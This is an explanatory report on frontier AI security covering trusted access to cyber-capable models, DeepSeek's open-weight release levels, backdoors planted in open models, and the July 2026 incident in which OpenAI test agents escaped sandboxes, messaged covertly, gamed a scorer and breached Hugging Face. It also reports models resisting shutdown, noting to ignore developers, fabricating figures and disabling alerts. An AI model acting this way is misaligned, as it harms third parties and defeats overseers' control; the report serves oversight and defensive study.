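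*OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*, from the financial news site PYMNTS, warns that OpenAI had begun selling to the public abilities comparable to those it had restricted to vetted teams two weeks earlier, and that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as defenders. This confuses what the model can do with what a customer can get it to do. An attacker who buys GPT-6.2 Astra gets the version with the default limits. But the warning has some basis, because both new models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. OpenAI then adjusted when the models refuse requests, and the security of the public version depends on how well that adjustment works.

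### How trusted access works

Trusted access starts with establishing who the user is. Individuals who want Daybreak Blue must be adults, have an eligible paid plan and pass an identity check. They must also register at least one hardware key, and OpenAI turns off passwords and text-message codes for their accounts. These login rules guard against account theft, which would otherwise be an easy way around the vetting.

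Applicants then explain what they want to do. An organisation may have to describe its security work, the tasks it wants help with, and the workspace it will use. OpenAI considers the risks and whether the applicant can strengthen security for others. A large contract does not guarantee approval.

The terms limit users to systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Users may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers. OpenAI also forbids work beyond the permission a user has been given, so a tester hired to examine a company's website may not move on to its payroll system. Identity checks do little to enforce this rule, because OpenAI can confirm that an applicant works for a security firm but will often have no easy way of knowing whether a server's owner has agreed to a test.

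Monitoring has to make up for some of that. Approval for Daybreak does not include zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep a customer's data. That requires a separate agreement, and customers who have one must set up an additional safety process before they can use GPT-6 Cyber. The looser safeguards also stay off until an approved user switches them on, so they don't apply to the organisation's ordinary traffic. This probably makes unusual requests easier to notice.

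OpenAI can withdraw access to the model because it runs on OpenAI's servers. It told existing individual users that they would lose access unless they met the new security requirements, including a hardware key, by 1 October 2026. Withdrawing access stops future requests, but the user keeps any exploits the model has already written.

### Confirming a software flaw

Suppose a volunteer maintains a small file-sharing program, and a stranger emails her to say that a flaw in it exposes private files. She wants to know whether the report is true.

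If she has an ordinary paid account, GPT-6.2 Astra can review her code, tell her whether the flaw looks real and suggest a fix. If she then asks for a working exploit to run on her own copy so she can be certain, the model will probably refuse, because OpenAI doesn't know that she maintains the program, and a criminal could paste in the same public code and make the same claim. If she asked Fable 5.2 instead, Opus 4.8 would answer.

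She then applies for Daybreak Blue, passes the identity check and buys a hardware key. GPT-6 Sol now refuses fewer of her requests when she assesses the report and tests her fix, but she still has the same access to GPT-6.2 Astra as any other customer. She probably can't get the exploit from either model, since OpenAI reserves exploit development for Red, which individuals can't apply for.

With her permission, a security company with Red approval could do the job for her by asking GPT-5.6 Cyber to build the exploit and run it on an isolated copy of the program. The model might still refuse occasionally, because some safeguards remain at this level. An organisation approved by Anthropic could send the same request to Mythos.

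### The objection from defenders

Defenders complain that these restrictions can leave them worse equipped than attackers. A criminal can ignore the rules, use a stolen account or run an open-weight model, while a law-abiding engineer has to accept a model's refusal. In August 2026, many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

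The best-known example comes from the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents in July 2026. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the database company Neo4j, said that Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones. Rathle doesn't work for Hugging Face, and he didn't specify which models it had tried or whether a better one would have changed the outcome. But his account is plausible, because responding to an attack requires examining malicious code and stolen passwords, and a filter can easily mistake that work for an attack.

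OpenAI has responded by vetting more defenders rather than loosening the model for everyone. It argues that defenders have less and less time to prepare before attackers use AI on a large scale, and it offered GPT-5.6-Cyber partly to address complaints about refusals. Anthropic has also expanded its verification programmes and now blocks fewer harmless requests. Some defenders have benefited. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's vulnerability discovery metrics in the company's scans of Firefox.

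This reply is convincing for an organisation like Mozilla, which has a security team and a close relationship with Anthropic. It is weaker for a company that has never applied and discovers an intruder on a Saturday night, because approval requires a review. The AI companies could reduce this problem by approving likely targets in advance or by offering faster review during an attack. The volunteer with the file-sharing program would still be at a disadvantage, even though large companies may well depend on her code.

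## Open-weight release: DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

Trusted access works because the model stays on the developer's servers, where the company can check who is using it and cut them off. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control over every user. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reputation on publishing weights. In July 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that it would open even its most powerful models, according to АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, a Russian news report. On 3 December the company published a policy that allows it to withhold some of them.

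### What publication does to each control

Classifiers, monitoring, account bans and rate limits stop working once people run the model on their own computers. The model's training to refuse carries over, since it is part of the weights, but users can remove it by fine-tuning. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) adds that users can also secretly train harmful abilities into the model.

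Recalling an open-weight model after release also fails. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out after release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn, but copies stayed in circulation.

RAND's security levels now matter only for the developer's unreleased models. The developer still decides whether to publish a model and what its weights contain, so it can, for example, leave dangerous material out of the training data. It can also attach a licence that forbids certain uses, though it would have to discover a violation and then sue the user. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify a model with very few conditions. Any other safeguards depend on what each user installs. A hospital can put its own filters around a downloaded model, and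 a cloud company that hosts one can monitor its customers, but a criminal will presumably use no safeguards.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. The company places each new model at one of three levels in each area by comparing it with other companies' models. The table combines the accounts in 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a Chinese business news report, and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

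| Level | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, strict safeguards and approval by its ethics committee; the company also considers a staged release |
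| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | The L2 analysis and approval, plus an internally documented margin of safety |

The comparison by area matters because a model can trail the leaders in general rankings and still be unusually good at something dangerous. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) describes the margin of safety as the gap between the risk remaining after safeguards and the level the company considers unacceptable. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can suspend the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). DeepSeek approves its online service separately, so customers might be able to use a model through the website or API even if they can't download it.

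A model's level can fall without any change in the model, because the levels depend on what competitors have released. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that equals the best closed model at finding software flaws. That model is at L3. If closed models then improve, it drops to L2, and if another company publishes a stronger open-weight model, it drops to L1.

The argument for this rests on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already get. It has the same weakness as OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases, because several companies could each justify a release by pointing to the others. The red lines should prevent this, since they don't have to change when a competitor releases something. However, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, DeepSeek says they rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion.

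The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and teams including safety, legal, product and operations. Outside experts join when the company thinks it necessary, so the people who apply the policy mostly work for the company that wants to release the model. DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to withhold its best models, because customers who can't download them may pay to use them online. Since the company documents the margin of safety internally, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it based a particular decision on safety or revenue.

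Outsiders can learn little else from DeepSeek's record. SCMP's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported, citing an unnamed source, that in 2025 DeepSeek had tested its models for severe risks without announcing the results. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral. Chinese developers commonly publish little about their safety testing. Actualno cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6%, or about 31, of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

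The policy is still a real change for a company whose founder had recently promised to open everything. DeepSeek has not yet named a model it will withhold, so nobody knows how strictly it will apply the L3 condition.

### Testing for the worst case

DeepSeek plans to test every model it might publish with its online service's filters turned off. This is sensible, because the filters can hide much of a model's unsafe behavior. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports an outside evaluation by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. If those figures are right, testing only the online service would have missed most of this behavior.

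Testing a model with its filters removed shows what a user gets on the day of the download, but not what the model could do after someone retrains it. DeepSeek also tests a model's propensities, or what it tends to do, because it reasons that a model able to deceive people is less dangerous if it has no tendency to. This distinction is useful for a model on the company's own servers, but much less reassuring for published weights, because a user can change the tendency by fine-tuning.

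OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It fine-tuned its own model to be as dangerous as possible, as an attacker might, and measured the result. According to Zhang's summary, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Other open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, performed comparably. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

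OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss could make new biological capabilities available, and published it. The other open-weight models had similar scores, which suggests that the addition was small, but also that much of the danger already existed in models people could download.

A test like this probably overstates what an amateur could do, because OpenAI's researchers know far more about fine-tuning than most criminals. It could also understate the long-term risk, because the weights will still be available if someone finds a better way to retrain the model in 2028.

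David Krueger, a machine learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could respond to such doubts by adding safeguards and continuing to test, which a developer can't do once it has published the weights.

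Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker before they run a test, including technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. A test showing that a model doesn't help a lone amateur in a week provides very little evidence about whether it would help a funded group with a year. Specifying the attacker wouldn't make the tests conclusive, but it would make it easier to see which attackers a developer had left out.

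### What other Chinese developers have done

Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have also become more cautious, mainly about cyberattacks. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

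Withholding the weights is the most dependable of these measures because it keeps all the controls that publication removes. Reducing an ability before release preserves more of the benefits of openness, but its value depends on how hard the ability is to restore. A little fine-tuning may be enough to get attack code from a model that merely refuses to write it. Teaching the skill to a model that never learned it would probably take much more, although any good programming model already has part of the skill. Z.AI's warnings give a head start to defenders who act on them, but they don't limit the model.

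These companies may be responding to the government as much as to the danger. China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict deploying language models overseas if officials consider them "world-leading". A company that expects such a ban has good reason to weaken or withhold a model, whatever it thinks of the risk. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, did cite safety, saying that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become capable of doing harm.

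### What the customer has to check

Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises a joint paper of October 2026 in which Microsoft and NVIDIA set out what a customer takes on by downloading a model. The companies don't treat open weights as dangerous in themselves, because the risk also depends on how the model is used and what safeguards surround it. They sort the risks into 30 types, under headings such as cybersecurity, data protection and bias.

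The first recommendation is to "establish provenance before behavior". The customer should use the developer's cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one the developer published, and only then test how the model behaves. If there is no signature, the customer should record the file's integrity as an open risk.

The order matters because someone may have altered the file before it reached the customer. Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections while leaving its performance intact. A bank that downloads a compressed copy from a third party might find that it summarises loan files well and not notice that it no longer refuses anything.

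Deliberate tampering is even harder to find by testing. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. When given a particular trigger, the model leaked a project's passwords and keys. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

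A tester who doesn't know the trigger is very unlikely to find it. If the trigger is four words, each from a list of 10,000, there are ten quadrillion possible sequences, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take more than 300,000 years. Microsoft and NVIDIA write, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." A signature check reveals any tampering after signing, whether or not anyone knows the trigger.

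Checking a signature can't detect harm introduced in the original training, and researchers at the security company F5 Labs point out that developers of open-weight models usually don't disclose their training data. Behavioural tests and monitoring after deployment are therefore still necessary. Microsoft and NVIDIA also recommend controls that the customer can update quickly, such as filters, access restrictions and human oversight, because retrained weights may arrive long after a new threat appears.

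### The case for and against publishing

The case against publishing the most capable models is that a mistake is permanent. An attacker needs only one successful method, while defenders have to cover every weakness, and Zhang cites early polling of experts that suggests AI may favour attackers in the short term. Ding and Anderson report that hackers have already used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, according to researchers at the security company CrowdStrike. Transformer, which is critical of DeepSeek, nevertheless said that the company's V3.2 model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, and that there were few known concrete cases of serious harm from its models. It argued that developers should test before a model becomes dangerous, since they can't take it back once it's released.

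Supporters reply that published weights let many more people examine a model. Outside researchers can look for faults without the developer's permission, and DeepSeek argues that this improves transparency and strengthens society's defences. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) emphasises competition, because free access to an expensive technology lets smaller companies build on it. Scrutiny is a strong argument for publishing models in general, but a weaker one for publishing a model near a dangerous threshold, because finding a fault in published weights doesn't fix the copies that people already have.

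Independence from suppliers may be the most practical benefit of open weights. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patient records to another company, and no supplier can switch it off. An order like the one that suspended Claude Fable 5 would not have cut off a company running an open-weight model on its own servers. Defenders benefit too. Hugging Face, for example, turned to open models during the July attack.

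The balance also depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Zhang cites a 2025 estimate of six months to a year. In cybersecurity, defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a similarly capable model. DeepSeek's stricter condition for L3 would help preserve the lag, because it makes the company less likely to publish a model that matches the closed ones. The lag helps a factory much less if it takes years to replace its old software, and it offers little protection against a biological weapon, for which there may be no fix to install.

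## The Hugging Face incident and containment of models inside the developer

Safeguards against misuse by customers and against theft do not limit what a model does while its developer is training and testing it. In July 2026, AI agents running inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the platform where many developers publish open-weight models. No customer had access to the model that carried out most of the attack, and OpenAI never planned to release it.

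### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could attack software. In the test, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. It also turned off some of the safeguards its products use, because a refusal shows little about whether a model could do the task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to a research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol also took part.

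On 8 July agents got past the controls and reached the internet. They looked for material that might help with their tasks and reasoned that Hugging Face could have it. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. From 13 July agents also attacked OpenAI's network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster.

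Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended. OpenAI linked this activity to the break-in the next day and announced the link on 21 July.

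The agents were supposed to work separately, but they left messages for one another in an internal service meant for something else. They divided the work and sometimes described themselves as a "swarm" or "collective". One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the activity clearly unethical in its written reasoning.

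### Why the agents kept going

Neither company found any intent to do damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents.

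Cheating and persistence reinforced each other. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Agents got no reward for stopping when they couldn't solve a task, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had increased during an earlier training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had then reinforced it.

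The agents also often reasoned about how to satisfy the test's scorer. OpenAI found that most of them had already got the right answer by cheating. Some had read online that the test also checks whether an agent found the answer in the intended way, and agents shared this on the message board. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face, hoping to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, so the intrusion didn't improve their scores.

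### Missed warnings and missing safeguards

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after the agents' activity crashed the shared service. It fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, one day before agents reached the internet again. The leaders handling the July response did not know how important the agents' messages were.

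OpenAI also had safeguards that it was not using in these tests. One was chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second model reads the reasoning an agent writes as it works and flags signs of misconduct. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved the monitoring using lessons from the incident. In a later test, running the model with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

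*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many incidents of this kind. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that inadequate controls and unexpectedly fast progress in the models both contributed. The June alert supports the experts' view, since the staff who received it needed no new technology to stop the test. But the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws, and ordinary good practice can't fix a flaw before someone finds it.

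### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that it had set up incorrectly. The earliest breach was in April. One of the models published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of such admissions after the Hugging Face breach, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. The Anthropic cases make it harder to blame the July Hugging Face incident on one company's research model, because Anthropic trained its models separately and made different mistakes.

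### Keeping the model away from outside systems

Most of the security measures in RAND's levels and Anthropic's ASL-3 standard restrict people's access to a model. After July, developers also had to prevent the model from reaching other people's systems, and to do so before release. Some tools, such as limits on network connections, serve both purposes, but security guards and two-party approval for access to the weights would not have helped Hugging Face.

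Older rules did not cover this situation well. OpenAI's rule on safeguards during development did not yet apply in July because none of its models had officially reached the Critical level. Its rule for models at the High level covered large-scale internal use, which does not clearly include a safety test. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models.

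Developers have to remove a model's safeguards to find out how dangerous it could be, so containment matters most during testing. For such tests, *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, warns organisations not to rely only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. It recommends giving agents few permissions, using credentials that expire quickly and that staff can revoke, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

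### Two pauses at OpenAI

After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and moved staff to security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives scores. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the incident and its concerns about Astra.

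The company began to require chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or testing. It also introduced a 30-minute limit for the most severe alerts, after which staff should pause the activity if they have not established that the alert is false.

On 20 September an agent in training reached an outside chatbot that its sandbox should have made inaccessible. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. Stopping the job then took about two and a half hours. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the job should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether to stop it themselves. If the alert counted as severe,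 the response took about five times as long as the new rule allowed. Detection was clearly faster than in July, when it took days, but the response was still slow.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It added blocks at two independent layers, and the models had no internet connection when training resumed, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report.

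Anthropic also slowed some of its work. At the end of August, it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. It later delayed the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic says it made that decision independently of any security incidents. The delay is therefore not evidence of how the company responds to one.

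### Safety cases before training

Safety cases come from industries where failure can kill people, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The idea of applying them to AI development is older than the July incident. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

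In September 2026 OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misconduct by models. A safety case for a training run might claim, for example, that the model cannot reach the internet. The developer would support this claim with the results of attempts to get out, and explain how quickly it would notice and stop a model that succeeded. Writing the argument down lets a reviewer find the weak step. A reviewer in July might have asked why the monitoring that OpenAI used on many training runs did not cover its most dangerous tests.

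*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job that runs a model as an agent. Only six weeks earlier, the company had described safety cases as something it was building towards, and admitted that it was difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. An approved safety case for a single research job is therefore probably much less thorough than the term suggests.

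### Four layers and three stages

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published its fullest account of how it controls a model between training and release. It relies on four layers of protection:

- Alignment makes the model itself behave as its developers intend.
- Sandboxing limits the files, tools and networks that the model can reach.
- Blocking safeguards, such as classifiers, judge users' requests and the model's actions and stop dangerous ones.
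- Monitoring looks for unusual behaviour, so that staff or automatic systems can investigate and intervene.

Each layer's importance changes as the model moves from research to staff use and then to public use. The table is based on 日本時事新聞's account.

| Stage | Where the model runs | Layers that carry most weight | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers, without live internet access | Sandboxing and monitoring | OpenAI does not yet know whether it can trust the model's behaviour |
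| Internal use | Outside isolation, with staff using it for real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | The model needs access to company systems to be useful |
| External use | With customers and the public | Alignment, classifiers and investigations after the event | Users, tasks and settings multiply, and some users want to cause harm |

A model must pass a review of its safety and safeguards before it moves to each new stage. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. If the evidence is insufficient, the company can stop training or withhold the release.

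### One model through the three stages

Suppose OpenAI is training a model to repair software. During research, it gives the model a broken program that needs a file from the internet. The model can't download the file, so it can't finish the task. Like the agents in July, it may look for a way out of the environment it is confined to.

Three barriers should keep a model from reaching the internet. A sandbox restricts its permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a boundary around the whole group of computers blocks internet access. Another model monitors everything it does. If it reaches the internet anyway, the system calls the security team and stops the job automatically. OpenAI is also trying to remove the incentive to break out by rewarding models that recognise a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely.

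OpenAI gives three reasons for being so strict at this stage: the model has not completed its safety training, it may take thousands of actions that no person checks individually, and research can involve much larger groups of agents than ordinary use. The company used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

After the model passes its review, OpenAI's engineers start using it, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a big change in risk. Before allowing this access, the company tests whether the model evades security restrictions, and it replays records of earlier programming work to see how the model would behave. It also installs the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have.

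An engineer asks the model to repair a program with help from a second agent. The model tries to upload the code to a public website so that the second agent can fetch it. This mistake is realistic: OpenAI has disclosed that agents shared a workbook this way despite instructions to use only local files. A tool called Auto-Review should flag the upload as risky and refer the decision to the engineer. If it doesn't, monitoring may still catch the upload, because at this stage it focuses particularly on data leaving the company.

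Monitoring can fail here too, because the model may be able to change the systems that monitor it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages and it applied the instruction to the alerts. Internal use may therefore be the riskiest of the three stages. The model has left the sandbox and can damage the company's own systems, but it has not yet gone through all the tests done before a public release.

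Before the release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and an automated system that attacks the model's safeguards. It also reviews alerts from internal use for changes in the model's behaviour, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. After the release, customers use the model to repair their own programs, and a few ask it to write malicious software. The model's training and the classifiers should stop most of these requests. Investigators look for the rest, partly by comparing activity across accounts, since someone might spread a suspicious project over several. Security professionals who need more help can apply to Daybreak.

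### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

After the September incident, OpenAI built Control Room, a central system that can stop any research job, and announced it on 9 November. Each job receives an identification number. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If someone has stopped the job, the software produces no more output for it.

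The check works independently of the researcher's own program, because researchers write many programs and change them often, and OpenAI could not count on each one to include a working stop button. After a stop order, a program may continue running, but it gets no more output from the model. If Control Room fails, the software denies every request. OpenAI applied this safeguard first to its frontier research.

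Stopping a job takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores permissions instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI's *Control Room* measures this from the decision to intervene, so the figure excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. In September, Control Room would have saved very little time if staff had still spent two and a half hours deciding. If the monitor had sent the stop order automatically, which OpenAI's design allows, the incident would have lasted less than 16 minutes.

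The Hugging Face incident gives a rough idea of the difference. If the agents had spread 17,000 events evenly over three days, they would have produced about two in 35 seconds and about 590 in two and a half hours. The actual counts could differ because agents don't work evenly, and even a single action can do serious damage.

### Reporting incidents

On 16 September, OpenAI announced a framework for disclosing misconduct by its models and disclosed six incidents. The earliest dated from the previous October, about 11 months before it became public. In one case, an unreleased model from the Astra family wrote itself notes that included directions to ignore developer messages. OpenAI found 27 such notes. In another, a model used leaked credentials and made up earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones.

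Any OpenAI employee can propose an incident for disclosure, even if it caused no harm. Safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. The company promises to report an incident within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, generally of complex cases involving other organisations, take longer and have no fixed deadline. In such cases the company may publish an early notice, but it can delay details for legal or security reasons. Employees can appeal to senior leaders if they think the company is wrongly keeping an incident private.

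The short deadlines apply to the simpler cases, and an incident like the one at Hugging Face would almost certainly go on the slowest track. The framework is also voluntary, and OpenAI decides what counts as an incident. California's attorney general, who is suing the company, counts 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He and OpenAI may define the term differently, which is one reason a common standard would help. Chen told Fried and Sabin that no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards existed.

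### Who says the new measures work

Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the rebuilt training environment and published some of the results in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It is better for OpenAI to find these weaknesses in its own tests than for a model to find them during training. But the improved barriers still had weaknesses, and outsiders can't tell how many the tests missed.

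Control Room has even less independent evidence behind it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent measurements of the system's performance or figures on how often it has stopped a job or acted on a false alarm. OpenAI also acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

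An independent report by METR and the research group Redwood Research examined what went wrong in July but did not assess whether the new protections work. OpenAI has since signed agreements for four outside evaluators, including METR, to examine alignment and monitoring during its largest reinforcement learning run.

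## What the law requires and who checks: the EU code and US state laws

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because it had written the pledge itself. Developers of the most capable models now also have legal duties, which took effect in the European Union in August 2025 and in California in January 2026. These laws cover both safe deployment and the security of model weights, but they leave most of the details to the developer, so their effect depends heavily on whether outsiders can check what the developer does.

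### Safety and security in EU law

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses that risk. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Testing, safeguards and security are separate legal duties, so doing well on one doesn't excuse neglecting another.

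A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses, as Meta did, has to show compliance another way. The Code's Safety and Security chapter has separate commitments on safety mitigations and security mitigations. Safety mitigations include filtering the training data, screening inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and releasing it in stages. They should withstand jailbreaks and attempts to remove them by fine-tuning.

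Security mitigations protect the model from theft and from unauthorised access or release. The provider must define a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the provider expects given what its models can do. The Code does not require any of RAND's security levels, so a provider has some freedom to decide whether it must plan for a foreign intelligence service.

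The Code treats a model that copies its own weights out as an insider threat. Like a dishonest employee, such a model is already inside the network and has a legitimate reason to use some of its systems. Providers must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying itself out, within five days.

The security commitment exempts models that are less capable than at least one open-weight model. A thief would gain very little by stealing such a model, since a better one is available to download. As with DeepSeek's release levels, a provider's duty can end because of what a competitor publishes.

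Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market, though withdrawal would achieve much less for an open-weight model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 was the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). It relies much more on disclosure than an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

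The law requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks and protects unreleased weights from tampering and theft. The framework must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. The developer must follow its framework, and the attorney general can seek penalties if it doesn't.

SB 53 thus makes a company's policy close to legally enforceable, but the company still decides what the policy says. Stelling and colleagues criticised voluntary frameworks for being so vague that outsiders could not tell whether a company had followed them. SB 53 could encourage more vagueness, because a precise commitment now carries a legal risk that a vague one largely avoids.

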